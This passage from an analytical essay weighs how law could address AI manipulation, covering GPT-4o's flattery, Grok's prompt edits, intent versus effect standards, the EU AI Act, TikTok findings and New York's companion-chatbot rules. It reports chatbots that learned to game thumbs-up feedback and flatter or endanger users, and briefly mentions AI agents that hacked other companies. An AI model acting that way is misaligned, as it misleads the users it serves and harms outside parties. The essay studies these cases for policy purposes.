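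A ban that also covered recklessness would be more likely to apply, since OpenAI launched the update despite warnings. Accounts differ on how clear those warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone. Three employees told the New York Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which an investigator would want to read. The decision to keep GG looks worse in one respect, because by then the company knew that the model flattered people. The flattery was still drift rather than deliberate manipulation, since OpenAI kept GG for its skill at maths, science and coding.

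Publishing the system prompt wouldn't have revealed the cause either, since OpenAI traced the flattery to training. Publishing the reward signals might have helped a little. Williams and colleagues had already published their experiments with thumbs-up ratings, so an informed outsider might have known what to test for. But OpenAI's own staff knew about the new signal and still didn't run that test.

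xAI's rule against editing the prompt without review would have been irrelevant at OpenAI, where nobody had bypassed anything. The update went through the normal process and the company approved it. Holding the managers who approved it to account might make the next ones more careful, but an extra signature would help only if the person signing looked for flattery and had the power to stop the launch. xAI's round-the-clock monitoring does transfer. OpenAI was watching early usage and feedback that weekend, which is how it came to act by Sunday, although by then the flattering model had already reached its users.

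A better reward signal would not have prevented Grok's February and May edits, because both changed the prompt. Training can still limit what an edit achieves. In one reply in May, Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" and cited a South African court that had called the story "imagined". Grok's answers on abortion also stayed left of centre under every prompt the Times tried up to 11 July. A developer could in principle reward a model for resisting one-sided instructions, which might weaken the effect of an edit by a lone employee.

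The operator, however, decides what to reward. xAI told the people who label its training examples to mark any that expressed "woke ideology", according to internal documents reviewed by Business Insider and mentioned in *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. Even a company that trains for honesty may allow exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, explicit instructions from the company, a developer or a user could override the rule against misleading people.

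Tests like those OpenAI promised to run before each launch would have caught the May edit only if xAI had run them on every change to the prompt, with no way to skip them. Someone who could get past the review could perhaps have got past the tests too. According to xAI's full July statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, the company already tested Grok's prompt against a range of user types before releases, yet the faulty code still went live.

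The remedies for drift would have been more useful against the July posts. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", which is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o. A sycophancy test that included hostile users might well have caught the problem. A ban on steering would have been harder to apply because, although someone had once written the old instructions, nobody meant to switch them back on or wanted praise of Hitler, if xAI's account is right. The episode wasn't quite drift either, because it came from a coding error and not from training.

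The lines that xAI added over the 4 July weekend are a better example of steering. The company published them, and nothing suggests that an employee acted without permission. xAI could reply that it was correcting a left-wing bias, not introducing a right-wing one, and a regulator would need some standard of neutrality to answer that. The safeguards xAI adopted in May were designed to stop staff from changing Grok's politics without the company's approval, but in July the company made the change itself.

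## Tools aimed at intent: bans, disclosure duties and operator accountability

Most people would say that the owner who slants the news assistant against the driving charge is manipulating its users. It is less clear whether the company whose users drifted to the same view manipulated them, since nobody there was trying to turn them against anything. Philosophers disagree about whether there can be manipulation without a manipulator, and the reach of a ban on "manipulation" depends on which answer a court accepts.

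### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. On this view, covertness matters because people can take into account an influence they know about.

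The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks manipulation can happen in the open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he imagines a marketing expert who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and knows why the adverts appear, but starts to have doubts anyway. Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons for doing so. The manipulator may still plan the scheme with great care.

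Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a good test case, in which an engineer builds a feed to suggest videos and adverts that will interest people, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. Sympathizers and horrified viewers both keep watching videos that urge insurrection, so the trained feed shows these videos alongside adverts for guns, a result the engineer did not foresee.

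If manipulation is intentional hidden influence, this feed doesn't manipulate anyone, because nobody intended the influence. Its users may well be unaware of what is influencing them, though. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, likewise see something covert in recommenders that change users' preferences, even though every item is in plain view.

Under the careless-influence definition, the company behind the news assistant manipulated users into coming back, because it wanted them to return and didn't care whether it gave them good reasons to. But the definition doesn't cover their change of opinion, because the company never aimed to make them hostile to the charge.

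In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) no longer requires a human aim for influence to be manipulative. Influence counts if it has a function, such as keeping people engaged, and if the goal of revealing reasons to them doesn't explain the choice of method. YouTube's "watch next" recommendations would qualify whatever their designers intended.

The account behind the Cardiff example also doesn't require intention, but it adds a condition to exclude accidents. A man who is three months sober might see a stranger who looks like his ex-partner and suddenly want to get drunk. The stranger's face bypasses his reasoning, but it doesn't look that way because of its effect on him. The insurrection videos, by contrast, are in the feed partly because they keep people watching against their better judgement. The news assistant meets this condition if it shows stories about furious drivers because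 anger brings users back, but not if users return out of curiosity and their hostility is a by-product, even though their opinions may have changed just as much.

These broader definitions risk covering too much. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling would count as manipulation, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That seems fine in philosophy, but a legislature would need another test to pick out the manipulation worth banning. The Cardiff piece avoids this problem with its practical advice that companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms, which is close to a standard courts already use.

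### The ladder of mental states

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes from 1962, has four mental states, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists from most to least blameworthy. Many states have adopted something similar. New Jersey's version, reproduced in Justia's *2020 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2020), says that people act purposely if a result is their "conscious object". Applied to the news assistant, the ladder looks like this:

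| Mental state | Meaning | What someone would have to prove about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the conscious object | It wanted users to turn against the charge |
| Knowledge | Practical certainty that the result will follow | It was practically certain that its tuning would turn them |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | It saw the risk and went ahead anyway |
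| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk one should have noticed | A reasonable company would have seen the risk, even if this one didn't |

Evidence is easier to find for lower levels of fault. Proving purpose may require an email from the owner, and proving knowledge may require the company's own surveys. A tester's warning could establish recklessness. For negligence, published research on similar systems might be enough, which an outsider can find without a court order.

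Civil law treats intent and negligence a little differently from criminal law. Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent* that in American tort law, a defendant can intend a harm without desiring it, if the defendant knew with substantial certainty that it would result. So a company that has seen hostility rise after every update might legally intend the next rise. Civil negligence is also easier to prove than criminal negligence, which requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

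### Whose state of mind counts

Intent is hard to attribute to a company because a company has no mind, and the people who work on a recommender each see only part of it. Courts have dealt with this problem in several ways.

One approach is to look for a responsible individual. Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, says in Melbourne Law School's *Corporate wrongdoers more likely to face justice* that requiring one made it "close to impossible" to catch corporate fraudsters. The approach would work against an owner who rewrote an AI's prompt, but when preferences drift unintentionally, there may be no such person to find.

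American courts sometimes combine what different employees knew, as Gervais and Nay note. Suppose one analyst at the news company knows that stories about angry drivers bring in most return visits, and another knows from surveys that people who read them turn against the charge. A court could conclude that the company knew both things, even if the analysts never spoke. This can establish knowledge, but it does little to establish purpose, because combining what the analysts knew doesn't show what the company wanted.

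Bant's *Catching the corporate conscience* proposes a different approach, called systems intentionality, and argues that a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and practices. In August 2024 the High Court of Australia decided a case about a training college that had removed two controls protecting students from exploitation. The judges unanimously found the college's conduct unconscionable, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*. The law firm Macpherson Kelley quotes Justice Gordon's view that "a corporate system can be understood as a manifestation of corporate intentionality".

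Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* attributes this view to the court as a whole and says the decision covers wrongdoing through AI. That may be too strong, because University of Western Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* credits only two of the judges, writing separately, with reasoning in line with Bant's model, and the case didn't involve a system that learns. The decision would be a good precedent against a news company that switched off a filter for inflammatory stories to get more return visits, but a weaker one against a company that never had such a filter. A court could go further and hold that any system that reliably angers users shows an intention to anger them, but this would remove the distinction between intent and effect.

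Gervais and Nay would sometimes treat an AI system's own conduct as intentional, while keeping people legally responsible for it. They told an AI agent to set up a web server, then sabotaged the work with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In 50 trials the agent often changed tactics but never changed its goal. Courts treat such persistence in people as evidence of purpose. The experiment doesn't help much with drift, because the researchers had given the agent its goal. By the same reasoning, a chatbot trained on approval might intend to win approval, but someone would still have to show that it intended to change the user's mind.

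### Objective standards for systems without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could escape liability by handing work to software that has no intentions. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose holding the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program to a standard of reasonableness in cases where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness if a human had acted.

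Ayres and Balkin's justification is that subjective standards exist mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to show that defendants understood their words could frighten people, partly so that others wouldn't censor themselves. They argue that AI programs have no such liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

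An AI developer that was liable whenever its assistant foreseeably changed someone's politics might make the assistant refuse to discuss politics at all. Ayres and Balkin consider users' interest in receiving information and conclude that it wouldn't justify a subjective standard. Their conclusion is more convincing for defamation, their main example, than for preference drift, because a court can check whether a chatbot has invented a criminal record but can't check a preference in that way.

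The proposal does help when one company trains a base model, another fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, because each would owe a duty suited to its role. For defamation, these duties include choosing training data carefully, testing for risks and updating the system as problems appear. One could write similar duties for preference drift without deciding who, if anyone, intended the influence.

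### What a purpose-based ban can do

Texas has banned a narrow kind of AI manipulation since January 2026. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. A US executive order of July 2025 applies a similar intent test to federal procurement. Agencies may buy language models only from developers who don't "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

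Bans, disclosure duties and operator accountability can deter someone who is deciding whether to steer users. An owner who wants to slant an assistant has to weigh the benefit against a penalty or a lost contract, and usually needs staff to carry out the plan, each of whom is a potential witness. The deterrent is weaker if the owner can get the same slant by choosing an objective that looks neutral and keeping quiet about the reason.

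A company whose system drifts has no such decision to reconsider. Suppose training on thumbs-up ratings leads a chatbot to encourage a despairing user's worst impulses. Texas wanted to prevent this sort of harm, but the developer didn't intend it and so probably hasn't broken this provision. A model that learns to echo each user's politics could likewise pass the procurement test, because its developer hasn't intentionally encoded any of those views.

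### What disclosure can expose

Legal disclosure duties cover different parts of the chain:

- **Sponsors.** Since October 2025, EU rules have required political adverts to name whoever paid for them. An owner who slants their own assistant may not have placed an advert at all.
- **Instructions.** Under the US procurement order, a vendor can show that it is open about ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.
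- **Design aims.** The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The AI Act requires most makers of general-purpose models to document what a model is designed to optimize for, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see the answer.

If manipulation depends on being hidden, disclosure could stop it directly, because users would know about the influence and could allow for it. Klenk's example of the marketing expert suggests that knowing isn't always enough, and whether labels change how users respond is a separate, empirical question. But disclosure can also work through journalists, rivals and regulators, who can embarrass or punish an operator even if most users never read what it discloses. That requires complete disclosure, and xAI's published prompts left out the lines it later blamed for Grok's antisemitic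 posts.

In the drift version of the news assistant, the company could publish its entire system prompt without revealing anything about the driving charge. It could also truthfully say that it ranks stories by predicted return visits. Neither disclosure would tell users that they were likely to become angrier, and the company might not know that itself. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) worries similarly that therapy chatbots could deepen a person's distress over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't address this.

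Of these duties, disclosing design aims is still the most useful against drift, because a regulator would at least know what to test for.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on why accountability usually needs a person. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. AI agents may have no such officeholder.

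Operators can keep a change log that records who edited a prompt or reward signal and when, and they can require a named manager to approve each edit. Personal liability gives that manager something to lose besides the company's money. In the Australian case, the regulator sought penalties from the college's chief executive under a law covering anyone "knowingly concerned in, or party to" a breach, and the High Court held the chief executive liable too. These measures should make it easier to find someone who deliberately steers an AI system, unless that person also controls the log.

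Logs are much less useful if every decision in them looks harmless. Suppose again that the news assistant's ranking raised opposition to the charge by 3 percentage points over six months, and that the company released 12 updates in that period, each adding a quarter of a point. To detect the effect of a single update, the company would need survey answers from about 630,000 users of each version, assuming a baseline near 50%, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Each manager who approved an update could truthfully say that the tests had found no change in opinion.

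The full 3 points would be much easier to detect. About 4,400 users in each group would be enough, provided the company had kept one group on the original version for all six months. A sign-off rule could require someone to approve the cumulative result as well as each update. But "knowingly concerned" is a demanding standard, and an executive who never saw a comparison with the original version might not meet it.

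### Whether foreseeability closes the gap

Defenders of these tools can reply that the problem is the requirement of purpose, and that knowledge and negligence standards can cover drift once it is foreseeable. Some drift is clearly foreseeable by now. Krook points out that Meta spent thousands of hours trying to provoke bad answers before it launched its celebrity chatbots in 2023, and concludes that companies know what can go wrong. Since OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o update, no developer can plausibly claim it had no reason to expect that training on user approval would produce flattery.

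Negligence law also removes some of the advantage of avoiding evidence of harm, because a company that never surveys its users can still be liable for what it should have known. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. This might apply to an executive who cancelled a survey for fear of the result.

This reply works best for injuries that courts already recognize. If a chatbot tuned for approval encourages a user who then dies by suicide, the relatives can cite the death, a transcript and a known risk. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube supports this, though it is under appeal.

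Changed opinions are much harder to bring under negligence law. Becoming hostile to a driving charge isn't normally an injury for which anyone can claim damages. Even if it were, a user would struggle to show that the assistant had caused it, because civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not. In the example, the ranking raised the number of opponents per 100 users by 3, to 55. If it moved nobody the other way, the chance that it changed any particular opponent's mind is 3 in 55, or about 5%.

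Without an agreed test for manipulation, a court also has little basis for deciding what a careful company would have done. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation by AI systems, even with access to the model. They added that outside researchers rarely get permission to monitor a live recommender, because the findings might embarrass its owner.

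A public regulator could avoid the problem of individual causation. Australia's law on unconscionable conduct can apply to a system of conduct, whether or not anyone identifies a particular victim. Under a law like that, a regulator would not need to work out which 3 users in every 100 the ranking had influenced. It would still have to persuade a court that the company had behaved unconscionably, which could be difficult if every story was true.

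## Legal standards based on effect instead of intent

Some laws apply based on the assistant's actual or likely effects on its users, regardless of what anyone at the news company wanted. Such a standard could cover both the owner who slants the prompt and the company whose system drifts. A court or regulator then has to decide how big a change matters, what caused it and whether it harmed anyone.

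### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
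3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the words "or the effect" weren't in the Commission's original proposal and were added during the negotiations.

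The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads each condition. They don't bind courts, but the national authorities that enforce the ban will probably follow them. Techniques are subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effect on their decisions, values or opinions. This is close to the broad definition that Bermúdez and colleagues proposed, and it covers much more than images flashed too fast to see. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

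A technique materially distorts behaviour only if it has more than a minor influence. The distortion need not have happened yet, as long as there is enough evidence that the system can cause it. People also need to understand how the system may be affecting their behaviour to make an informed decision. Users of a drifting system can hardly understand this if the company itself doesn't know how the system is affecting them.

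Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. *Recital 29* in the preamble to the EU AI Act adds that harms may accumulate over time, which fits gradual preference drift. But the ban does not cover manipulation that causes no significant harm, such as the European Commission's example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

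When assessing causation, authorities ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. A company isn't responsible for outside events that it could neither foresee nor control, such as a crisis in a user's personal life.

### A purposeful technique with an unintended effect

In Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, "purposefully" describes the technique, and "effect" describes what the technique does to people. On a strict reading, a company breaks the ban only if it manipulates people on purpose, and "effect" only means that the regulator doesn't have to prove the company wanted the decision those people made. The ban would then not cover a news company that tuned its assistant to make users return more often without intending to manipulate them.

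The European Commission rejects this reading. Its guidelines apply the ban to systems that "manipulate individuals without any human intending them to do so". For example, a system might pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or learn to game human feedback. Both are forms of drift. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up ratings, and it learned to game that feedback.

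The guidelines reconcile this with the word "purposefully" by stating that a technique can "objectively aim" to influence people and that a system can pursue implicit objectives of its own. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed a similar reading of an earlier draft of the Act. They would call a technique purposefully manipulative if training rewards the system for pursuing an outcome through actions people are largely unaware of. A court might find this reading strained, since "purposefully" normally describes people. The guidelines also advise authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

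A regulator could avoid the dispute over "purposefully" by alleging subliminal or deceptive techniques. The word doesn't apply to "subliminal", and the guidelines count misleading information as deceptive if it has the effect of deceiving people. False praise from a chatbot might count as deceptive.

The European Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It doesn't define "incidental". All drift is incidental in the everyday sense, but that reading would exempt the Commission's own example of gamed feedback. It makes more sense to treat behaviour as incidental if it happens by chance and as manipulative if training has made it systematic, which is roughly the distinction Franklin and colleagues make.

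The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that pushes some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. Even if nobody intended this, the chatbot breaches the ban if the company could have expected serious harm and took no appropriate measures to prevent it. In practice, this is close to a negligence standard with a high threshold for harm.

GPT-4o's flattery shows how the standard might work. OpenAI launched the update that caused it without testing for sycophancy, so a regulator could argue that the precautions were inadequate. The regulator would still have to show that the flattery impaired people's decisions and that serious harm was likely to follow.

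### Amendment and first enforcement

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. An online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the amendment withdrew nothing already in force, so the manipulation ban still stands.

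The new bans, which took effect on 2 December, deal with intent more clearly. Jarovsky (2026) quotes the conditions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A developer breaks the law if it intends its system to make such material, or if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. A business that merely uses a system breaks the law only if it uses it to make such material. Legislators could divide responsibility for manipulation in the same way, holding developers responsible for foreseeable drift and whoever instructed the system responsible for steering.

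No regulator seems to have tested the manipulation ban yet. The Act's first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Regulators could still address manipulation through the Act's rules on systemic risks. The Commission began enforcing those rules in August and lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks, according to McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

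### Consumer law and likely effects

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that mislead or pressure consumers into decisions such as buying something. The European Commission explains that a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The directive doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover a companion app that used invented crises to sell €10 subscriptions. But it protects only consumers' economic decisions in their dealings with businesses.

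The average-consumer standard works poorly for a system that treats each user differently. Someone testing Williams and colleagues' chatbot as an average user would probably have found nothing wrong, because it misbehaved only with the few users who would reward it. The AI Act's guidelines let authorities consider specific individuals instead of the average consumer when manipulation is very personalized.

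On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10, as quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would stop traders from running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to distort their economic behaviour in other ways. A list of forbidden designs would accompany the article.

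The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law covers. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface. For widespread breaches, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states' governments haven't yet taken positions.

As with the directive, a likely effect would be enough, but it is less clear how much drift Article 10 would cover. A court that thinks manipulation requires a manipulator might excuse a company whose system learned by itself to exploit anger, unless the resulting distortion was economic. The word "interface" is another obstacle, because it plainly covers a hidden cancel button, but a court would have to decide whether ranking stories is part of operating an interface.

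### Risk duties and the TikTok findings

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including risks to mental well-being, civic discourse and elections. They must examine both how their own recommender systems contribute to these risks and how outsiders might manipulate the service. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The articles don't ban any particular influence. A company can break them without intending harm, and a regulator doesn't have to identify a particular victim.

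In February 2026, the European Commission raised concerns about TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalized recommender (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). The Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November dealt with the videos the recommender shows. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more videos of that type the feed recommends. This can harm users when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

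In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Officials argued that each video might be harmless alone but that hundreds in a row damage mental well-being. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They also obtained internal documents and data, and one official said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They concluded that TikTok's safeguards don't work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

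The Commission's case against TikTok is probably the clearest example so far of a regulator acting on preference drift. The Commission doesn't have to show that TikTok wanted anyone to feel sad, only that the company assessed the risk badly or did too little about it. The findings are provisional, and TikTok can contest them. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well it has established the harm.

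TikTok had already identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but a duty to assess risks doesn't guarantee that a company measures them well. Isola points out that TikTok based its "medium" rating for the remaining risk partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Its main safeguard applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the removals don't show that the safeguard works.

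Collecting better evidence can expose people to harm. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A control group helps to prove what a system does to people, but a company that suspects serious harm has a strong reason to protect everyone immediately.

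### Unfairness and deception in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission Act, the main American consumer protection statute, bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test depends on intent, because the law aims mainly to protect consumers, and a false claim misleads them just as much if the company believes it. Most states have similar laws, although some require intent for certain claims.

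In mid-October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of the allegations described in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) are about what ChatGPT does. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends.

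Levy mentions no allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users paranoid or suicidal, and an ordinary unfairness claim wouldn't need one. Some of Iowa's language does suggest a purpose. The state accuses the chatbots of pretending to be compassionate while preying on the vulnerable, and its attorney general said that OpenAI was lying to Iowans. But the first accusation describes the software's behaviour, and the second concerns the company's honesty with the public.

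OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers and reminds people to take breaks. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, though a small number could still be very heavy users. The states have not yet proved their claims in court.

### The news assistant under each test

Suppose the news company sells subscriptions in the EU and the US and advertises its assistant as balanced. Its users turn against the driving charge, either because the owner gave the assistant hidden instructions or because the company tuned it to increase return visits.

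| Test | Hidden instructions | Tuning for return visits | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably a manipulative technique | Possibly one, if the system learned to exploit anger and the company took no precautions | Showing a decision that causes significant harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Breach if the claim of balance is likely to sell subscriptions | Same, if the ranking makes the claim misleading | Linking the slant to an economic decision |
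| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Probably manipulation | Depends on whether manipulation needs a manipulator | Showing that ranking is part of the interface |
| DSA, Articles 34–35 | Company must assess and reduce the risk to civic discourse | Same duty | Applies only to very large platforms and search engines |
| US deception | Breach if the claim of balance matters to consumers | Same, if the ranking makes the claim misleading | Company can drop the claim |
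| US unfairness | Breach only if users suffer substantial injury | Same | Treating a changed opinion as an injury |

Effect-based tests treat the deliberate and unintended versions much more alike than intent-based bans do. But people who turn against a driving charge haven't obviously suffered any harm. Under the AI Act, a regulator would first need to identify a decision, such as a vote against the charge in a referendum. It might then argue that losing the charge harms people who live beside busy roads, but it would have to show that the slant changed the result and that the charge would have cut pollution. If the assistant instead urged a furious user to attack the workers installing the cameras, the decision, the harm and the causal link would all be much clearer.

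### Objections and replies

Often nobody can prove what changed a particular person's mind, as the earlier calculation for the news assistant showed. Legal tests based on likely effects reduce this problem, because a regulator can compare groups of users without knowing which of them the system changed. The regulator still needs evidence that the system can have the effect, and the company holds most of that evidence.

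Effect-based law might also cover too much, since advertising, journalism and teaching all change what people do. The European Commission therefore excludes lawful persuasion from the AI Act's ban. One of its examples is a recommender based on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. This exclusion may be too broad, because such a recommender can drift as well. The Commission itself found that the "not interested" button on TikTok's feed stopped working after a while.

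Franklin and colleagues argue that the AI Act covers too little because it protects behaviour and not preferences. A system could change what someone wants now, and the harmful behaviour might come much later, when nobody connects it to the system. They also argue that a system that learns people's preferences ends up changing them, because it adapts what it shows people, which affects their behaviour and then their preferences. The Commission's guidelines partly address the lack of protection for preferences by mentioning effects on opinions and beliefs. But a violation of the Act still requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.

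One proposal would extend the ban to systems that "purposefully and materially" manipulate or distort preferences. That would protect users who haven't yet acted on a changed preference, but it would keep the disputed word "purposefully". Without that word, the ban could apply to every material change in preferences. If learning people's preferences always changes them, it could then cover most recommenders, including one that teaches somebody to like jazz.

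Gradual political change is the hardest case. The AI Act guidelines require the effects on individuals to be significant in each case, so slightly shifting millions of people's opinions probably wouldn't count, even if it decided an election. The Federal Trade Commission has held since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but that subjective harms, such as offence to people's social beliefs, don't ordinarily make a practice unfair.

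The DSA fits better, because it covers civic discourse and elections and doesn't require an individual victim. But a government that supports the driving charge could describe growing opposition to it as a systemic risk. One safeguard would be to regulate the size of a system's influence and not its direction, so that a company would have to reduce a 3-point shift whether it was toward or against the charge.

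In the United States, free speech law might protect deliberate steering more than unintended drift. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression when they follow its own content standards. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour also count as expression. An owner who deliberately puts one side of a debate first could therefore claim to be exercising editorial judgement, as a newspaper does, more easily than a company whose system learned that anger brings people back. But the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, so a regulator could more safely punish the owner for advertising a slanted assistant as balanced than for slanting it.

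## Listing forbidden features and ordering design changes

When a law forbids specific design features, regulators do not have to prove intent or effect, only that a product has one of those features. A settlement can do the same for one company by ordering changes to its product. New York, California, the European Commission and a coalition of states suing Meta all used this method in the second half of 2026, mostly to protect children.

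### New York's twelve features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), refers to "AI companions" but covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language. That presumably includes ChatGPT and Grok as well as apps that play a friend or partner. It exempts customer-service bots, as well as research and office tools that can't talk about anything else.

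With users under 18, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, is alive or has emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present anything as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user or behave sycophantically
- bring up the user's emotions, beyond directly answering a prompt
- use health or other personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
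- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general lists by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage the user to keep conversations secret, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help
- optimize engagement in a way that overrides its own safety guardrails
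- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

Flattery breaks the law whether it came from training on thumbs-up ratings or from a line in the system prompt, and nobody has to show that it changed or harmed the user. The attorney general can ask a court for up to $25,000 per violation, compensation, the company's gains, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

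The law counts users as minors only if the operator actually knows that they are under 18. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version of the law, objected that mandatory age checks contradict this test. But the checks stop companies from benefiting from not knowing users' ages. An operator can offer the listed features to adults only after checking their age, so a company that doesn't check has to remove those features for everyone in New York.

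### Off switches in Europe, a ban in California

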